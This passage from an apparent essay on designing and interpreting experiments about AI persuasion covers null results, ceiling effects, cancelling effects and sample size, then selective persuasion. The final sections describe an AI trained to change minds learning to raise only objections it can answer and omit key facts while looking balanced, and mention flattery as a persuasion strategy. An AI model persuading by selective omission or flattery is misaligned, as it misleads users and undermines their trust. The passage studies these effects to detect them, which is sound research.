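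If the raters did see a difference, fluent prose may have hidden it from ordinary readers. A language model can present a survey of volunteers as smoothly as a proper trial. To test this, the researcher can give another group the same evidence as a plain list. If strong evidence persuades more than weak evidence in the list but not in the essay, the style concealed the weakness. That would be worrying, because people normally read the essay version.

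A small or null difference may also mean that readers paid little attention. Comparing the groups given different motives to think will show this if argument quality affects only the attentive readers. Reading times also help, as does asking readers how the authority chose its schools. That question has to come after they report their beliefs, because it would otherwise point them to the flaw.

Participants may remember that the schools volunteered without knowing why that matters. The researcher can teach a random half of them why beforehand, using an unrelated example such as a diet that only keen dieters try. If the quality effect then appears in that half only, the untaught participants lacked this knowledge rather than being indifferent to evidence. The lesson may also make people generally suspicious, so the researcher should check that it weakens the poor argument more than the good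 one.

A *ceiling* can hide an effect when people already agree so strongly that their scores can barely rise. If agreement starts at 90 out of 100, weak arguments may raise it to 97 and strong ones to 98. Researchers can see a ceiling in the scores because many people will have chosen 100. Recruiting people who begin near the middle, as Costello and colleagues did, largely prevents it.

Two opposing effects can also cancel out, as they may have done in the larger Nijmegen experiment. In the school example, random selection might convince some readers and annoy others who dislike experimenting on children. Asking separately about absence and support for the policy would reveal this, because readers should believe more strongly that the policy would reduce absence even if they don't support it more. Comparing people who began on different sides would also help, since the strong version may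 persuade one side and provoke the other.

The sample may have been too small. The researcher can tell from the confidence interval, which will include effects she cares about if it was. She can't fix the problem by analyzing the same data further, but she can combine the result with those of other experiments.

The last possibility is that argument quality did not matter. A null result supports this conclusion, and the claim that the AI's influence bypassed reasons, only if raters saw a clear difference in quality, attentive and informed readers could still change their views, opposing effects did not cancel out, and the confidence interval excludes effects large enough to be of interest. Even then, some readers might have been persuaded by the good argument and would have relied on trust instead if it had been bad.

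The result also doesn't identify what changed people's minds. If the bare position worked as well as either message, the likely cause is the AI's endorsement. If both messages worked better than the bare position, the cause must be something they had in common, such as their length, confident tone or number of claims. In a conversation it could be flattery, the strategy Jones and colleagues found most closely associated with success. Finding out would take new experiments that vary each of these while holding the evidence constant.

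### A large effect from a selective persuader

A large quality effect suggests that the audience is responding to reasons, but the persuader may still be misleading them by offering only the strongest true arguments for one side.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human judgements of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Average ratings rose when people read an AI's argument for an answer and fell when they read its argument against one, so whoever chooses which argument to show can influence what people conclude.

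O'Keefe's figures suggest that persuaders have an incentive to be selective about which objections they mention. Refuting an objection makes a message slightly more persuasive, while mentioning one without refuting it makes the message slightly less persuasive. An AI trained to change minds would therefore learn to discuss the objections it can answer and omit the rest. Its messages would look balanced, and comparing strong and weak versions would not reveal the omission.

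To detect the effect of omitted facts, a study needs another group that reads the strong message together with the most important facts the AI left out. Suppose average agreement is 50 with no message, 55 after weak arguments, 65 after strong ones, and 52 after strong arguments plus the omitted facts. The quality effect is 10 points, so people responded to the quality of the arguments they read. But 13 of the 15 points gained by the strong message depended on the AI leaving those facts out.
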